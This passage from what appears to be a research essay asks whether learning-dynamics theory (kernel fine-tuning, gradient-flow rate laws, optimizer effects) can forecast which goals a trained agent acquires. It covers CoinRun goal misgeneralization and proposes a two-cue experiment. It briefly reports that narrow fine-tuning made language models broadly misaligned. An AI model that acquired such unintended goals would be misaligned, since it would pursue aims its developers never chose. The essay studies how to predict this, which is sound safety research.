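| Candidate goals named in advance | Lists of cues for tasks they designed | A way to list candidates for ordinary training data |
| The strength of each candidate in the real training data | Formulas for linear modes, kernel eigenfunctions and word co-occurrence | Formulas for cues such as a user's approval |
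| A rate law for the optimizer | Exact laws for gradient flow and idealized laws for Adam and Muon | Laws that account for noise and the coordinates of the weights |
| A treatment of data that change with the agent's behaviour | Theories that mostly assume a fixed source of data | Learning times when the agent helps to choose its own data |
| A pretrained starting point | Kernel measurements during language-model fine-tuning | Similar measurements throughout reinforcement learning |
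| A link from learning a cue to relying on it | Conditions for lasting reliance in small models | Conditions tested in large agents |
| A test outside the training distribution | Tests such as the moved coin and the permeable wall | Tests that separate all the plausible goals of a general-purpose system |

The first requirement may be the hardest to meet for language models, because a list of candidate goals can omit the one the model learns. Brown and Young cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made language models misaligned much more broadly. A forecast limited to goals related to the narrow task would have missed this, even with an accurate rate law.

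Changing data can alter even the simplest learning times. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and only the first earns a reward, of size 1. It chooses the first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an adjustable score. If a teacher always supplies the correct action, gradient flow on the usual classification loss gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 1 - p.$$

In reinforcement learning, the expected reward is $p$, and gradient flow on it gives

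$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p\,(1-p).$$

The extra factor $p$ appears because the agent learns from the rewarded action only when it tries that action. Starting from $p = 0.01$, the agent takes 5.6 units of time to reach $p = 0.5$ with a teacher and 108 without one. A habit the agent learns early can therefore slow its learning of a better alternative. The theories of learning order leave out this effect, because they assume the network sees the same distribution of examples whatever it does.

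### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Its features are the product of earlier training, so a theory that starts from small random weights doesn't apply directly. But if fine-tuning hardly changes those features, the kernel theory might apply with the pretrained model's own kernel. For an input $x_*$, the output after fine-tuning would be approximately

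$$f(x_*) \approx f_0(x_*) + \sum_i c_i\,K(x_*, x_i),$$

where $f_0$ is the pretrained model's output, $K$ is its neural tangent kernel, and $c_i$ is the total push from training example $i$. To forecast a goal, researchers would choose an $x_*$ in which the candidates conflict. They would have to measure $K$ in the pretrained model, since nobody can derive it from the architecture and the text.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions. For example, the model classified a review by choosing "great" or "terrible" to complete a sentence about it. They fine-tuned the model on 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random samples of the data for each task.

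They asked whether a classifier that used only the initial kernel could reach 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. They also checked whether a first-order approximation to the model recovered at least half the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel itself stayed nearly the same. The kernel classifier consistently passed on 12 tasks, and on eight of those, fine-tuning passed all three checks. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent:

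| Task | Fine-tuning | Initial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

Five tasks, including TREC and SNLI, consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompts was the cause. For TREC, the prompt was just a colon, which gives little indication of the task. They prove that a very wide model trains lazily if it can already nearly solve the task when prompted, because it then needs only a small adjustment. Without prompts, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it trailed by only 3 with a prompt.

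Training isn't necessarily lazy just because the kernel classifier performs well. On AG News with Adam, the kernel classifier did well and the kernel barely changed, but the first-order approximation recovered less than half the improvement from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was probably too large for the approximation to hold.

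The hand-set thresholds are also loose for predicting goals. A first-order approximation can miss almost half the improvement and still pass. If the part it misses determines what the model does when two goals conflict, the prediction will fail.

Other evidence often concerns weaker conditions than a fixed kernel. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) analysed how training on one response changes the probability of others. Their analysis explains why a common preference-training method can eventually make even the preferred responses less likely. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

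*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that uses the same analysis, stresses that this condition is much less strict than lazy training. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected one another stayed fairly stable. A stable ranking is not enough to predict learning times. If one influence grows from 3 to 30 while another stays at 2, their ranking stays the same but their ratio grows tenfold.

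A kernel can also change in a way that matters while staying very similar to the initial kernel. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernels of language models before and during fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they differ only in overall size. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the second grows to 10 while the eigenfunctions stay the same. The cosine similarity is still 0.996, but the network now learns the part of the target along the second eigenfunction ten times as fast. A goal that depends on that part could emerge much earlier than predicted from the initial kernel.

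Pretraining does seem to make the kernel more stable. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) found that the kernel of a pretrained network changed more slowly than that of a randomly initialized one. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies often assumed fine-tuning was nearly linear without measuring how close it was. It shows that a penalty on moving away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning nearly linear, so a developer who wanted predictable fine-tuning could try to enforce this condition. Some researchers still assume lazy training, as in *LARK* (2026), which uses the assumption to justify a method for choosing training examples.

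*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) finds that a simplified attention layer moves further from its theoretical kernel as it gets wider, which suggests feature learning. This need not contradict the fine-tuning results, because the theoretical kernel describes an infinitely wide network and the fine-tuning results concern the measured kernel of a pretrained model. A transformer could learn its features during pretraining and then change them little during fine-tuning.

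It is uncertain whether any of this extends to reinforcement learning. Malladi and colleagues tested only classification with few examples. Reinforcement learning that makes an existing behaviour more frequent may satisfy their condition that the model can already nearly do the task, but a long run that teaches a new skill probably does not.

Even if the kernel stayed constant during training, it wouldn't determine the learning rates alone, because its eigenvalues also depend on how often each input occurs. If a situation that has its own features falls from 10 per cent of the agent's experience to 1 per cent, its eigenvalue falls tenfold. Researchers would therefore have to predict the agent's experience as well as its learning. A pretrained model might also behave like the linear network with large, low-rank starting weights, whose loss fell exponentially before reaching plateaus. The initial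 kernel would then describe only the first part of training.

### Are coarse statistics enough?

Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call learning mechanics to predict coarse, aggregate properties of training, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety among its aims. They hope it will give regulators clearer terms for describing AI systems and help researchers explain how the mechanisms inside a trained network develop.

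They also answer several objections. One is that decades of work should already have produced a theory, and they reply that there are now far more researchers and far more phenomena to study. Another is that a full theory of large language models is a long way off. They agree, but point out that partial theories already help developers choose settings for large models. A third is that the field needs a theory of data instead, and they reply that it needs both.

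The objection to learning mechanics most relevant to goals is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their view, learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from goals and would have to connect to them through the study of internal mechanisms. They mention reinforcement learning only as a possible future application of solvable models.

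A sceptic can argue that goals depend on the details that aggregate statistics leave out, and CoinRun supports this. Suppose that the coin is at the end of 98 per cent of levels and, on average, halfway along the rest. Its average position is then 99 per cent of the way along a level, compared with 100 per cent if it were always at the end. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of levels greatly changed what agents pursued. A theory based on average positions would probably miss this effect.

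But the share of levels in which the coin is not at the end is also a coarse statistic, and it rises from 0 to 2 per cent. It is hard to know in advance that this is the statistic to measure, because someone must first have thought of both candidate goals. Brown and Young's results give some support to the optimistic view, since their model uses ten numbers to describe the preferences of an agent with 4.8 million weights. But they built the objects from a short list of shapes and colours, so they knew which features to include. For a language model, finding the right list of features would be a large part of the problem.

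### A test with two cues

A small experiment could test several of these requirements together. An agent walks through a room with a left exit and a right exit, only one of which leads to a reward. During training, a lamp always stands beside the rewarded exit, and a pattern of 16 floor tiles always points to it. The network receives one number for the lamp, $+L$ or $-L$, and one for each tile, $+1$ or $-1$. A positive number means left.

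At every step, the agent computes a score $f = \sum_i u_i x_i$ and goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Each coefficient $u_i$ is the product of two trainable weights, as in the linear networks with one path per input. The cues always agree in training, so the agent's changing behaviour affects how fast it learns but not, in the calculations below, how much it relies on each cue at a given level of skill.

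The experimenters write down three forecasts:

1. In lazy training by gradient descent, each coefficient grows in proportion to its input. The lamp contributes $L^2$ and the tiles contribute 16, up to a common factor.
2. In gradient descent from small, balanced weights, each coefficient grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its input. If $L$ is greater than 1, the lamp's coefficient pulls ahead of all the others.
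3. Under sign descent, all the coefficients grow equally. The lamp contributes $L$ and the tiles contribute 16.

The experimenters test the forecasts by placing the lamp at one exit and making the tiles point to the other. The table gives the predicted choice and the lamp's share of the training score when the agent is right 99.3 per cent of the time ($f = \pm5$). The small coefficients start at 0.001.

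| Training method | $L = 3$ | $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, gradient descent | Tiles (lamp's share 36%) | Lamp (61%) |
| Small weights, gradient descent | Lamp (96%) | Lamp (99%) |
| Sign descent | Tiles (16%) | Tiles (24%) |

The first forecast is wrong if lazy agents follow the same cue at both lamp strengths. The second is wrong if agents trained from small weights follow the tiles at either strength, and the third is wrong if agents trained by sign descent follow the lamp at either strength. If each run were equally likely to follow either cue, there would be only a 2 per cent chance that at least 15 of 20 runs would follow the predicted cue, so 15 would be a reasonable threshold to set in advance.

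The experimenters also need rooms with no lamp and no pattern. An agent that always goes left in those rooms has a habit that wasn't on the list of candidates. If the cues conflict and an agent wanders without reaching either exit, the result doesn't count for or against any of the forecasts, because the agent may have lost its competence.

For this simple network, the test mostly checks the calculations. A fully connected ReLU network would be a harder test because the cues share neurons. All the training inputs lie along one line, so gradient descent from small weights should turn the neurons towards that line and give the same answer as lazy training. At $L = 5$, agents trained by gradient descent should therefore follow the lamp, while agents trained with Adam should follow the tiles if Adam behaves like sign descent. Randomly rotating the inputs should weaken or remove this difference,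 because sign descent depends on the coordinate system.

If the agent were a pretrained language model, the experimenters would describe the room in words. Before fine-tuning, they would measure the model's preference when the cues conflict and its kernel between those situations and the training situations. Assuming lazy training by gradient descent, they could use these measurements to predict which cue the fine-tuned agent will follow. A rival prediction, based loosely on Brown and Young's results, is that the agent will keep the preference it had before fine-tuning.

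The experimenters should choose a lamp and a pattern for which the two forecasts disagree. If the agent switches to the cue the kernel forecast predicts, the persistence forecast is wrong. If it keeps its old preference, the kernel forecast is wrong. Measurements of the kernel during training could then show whether the features changed. If the kernel barely changed, the experimenters should check whether the agent's choices had changed the data it learned from.
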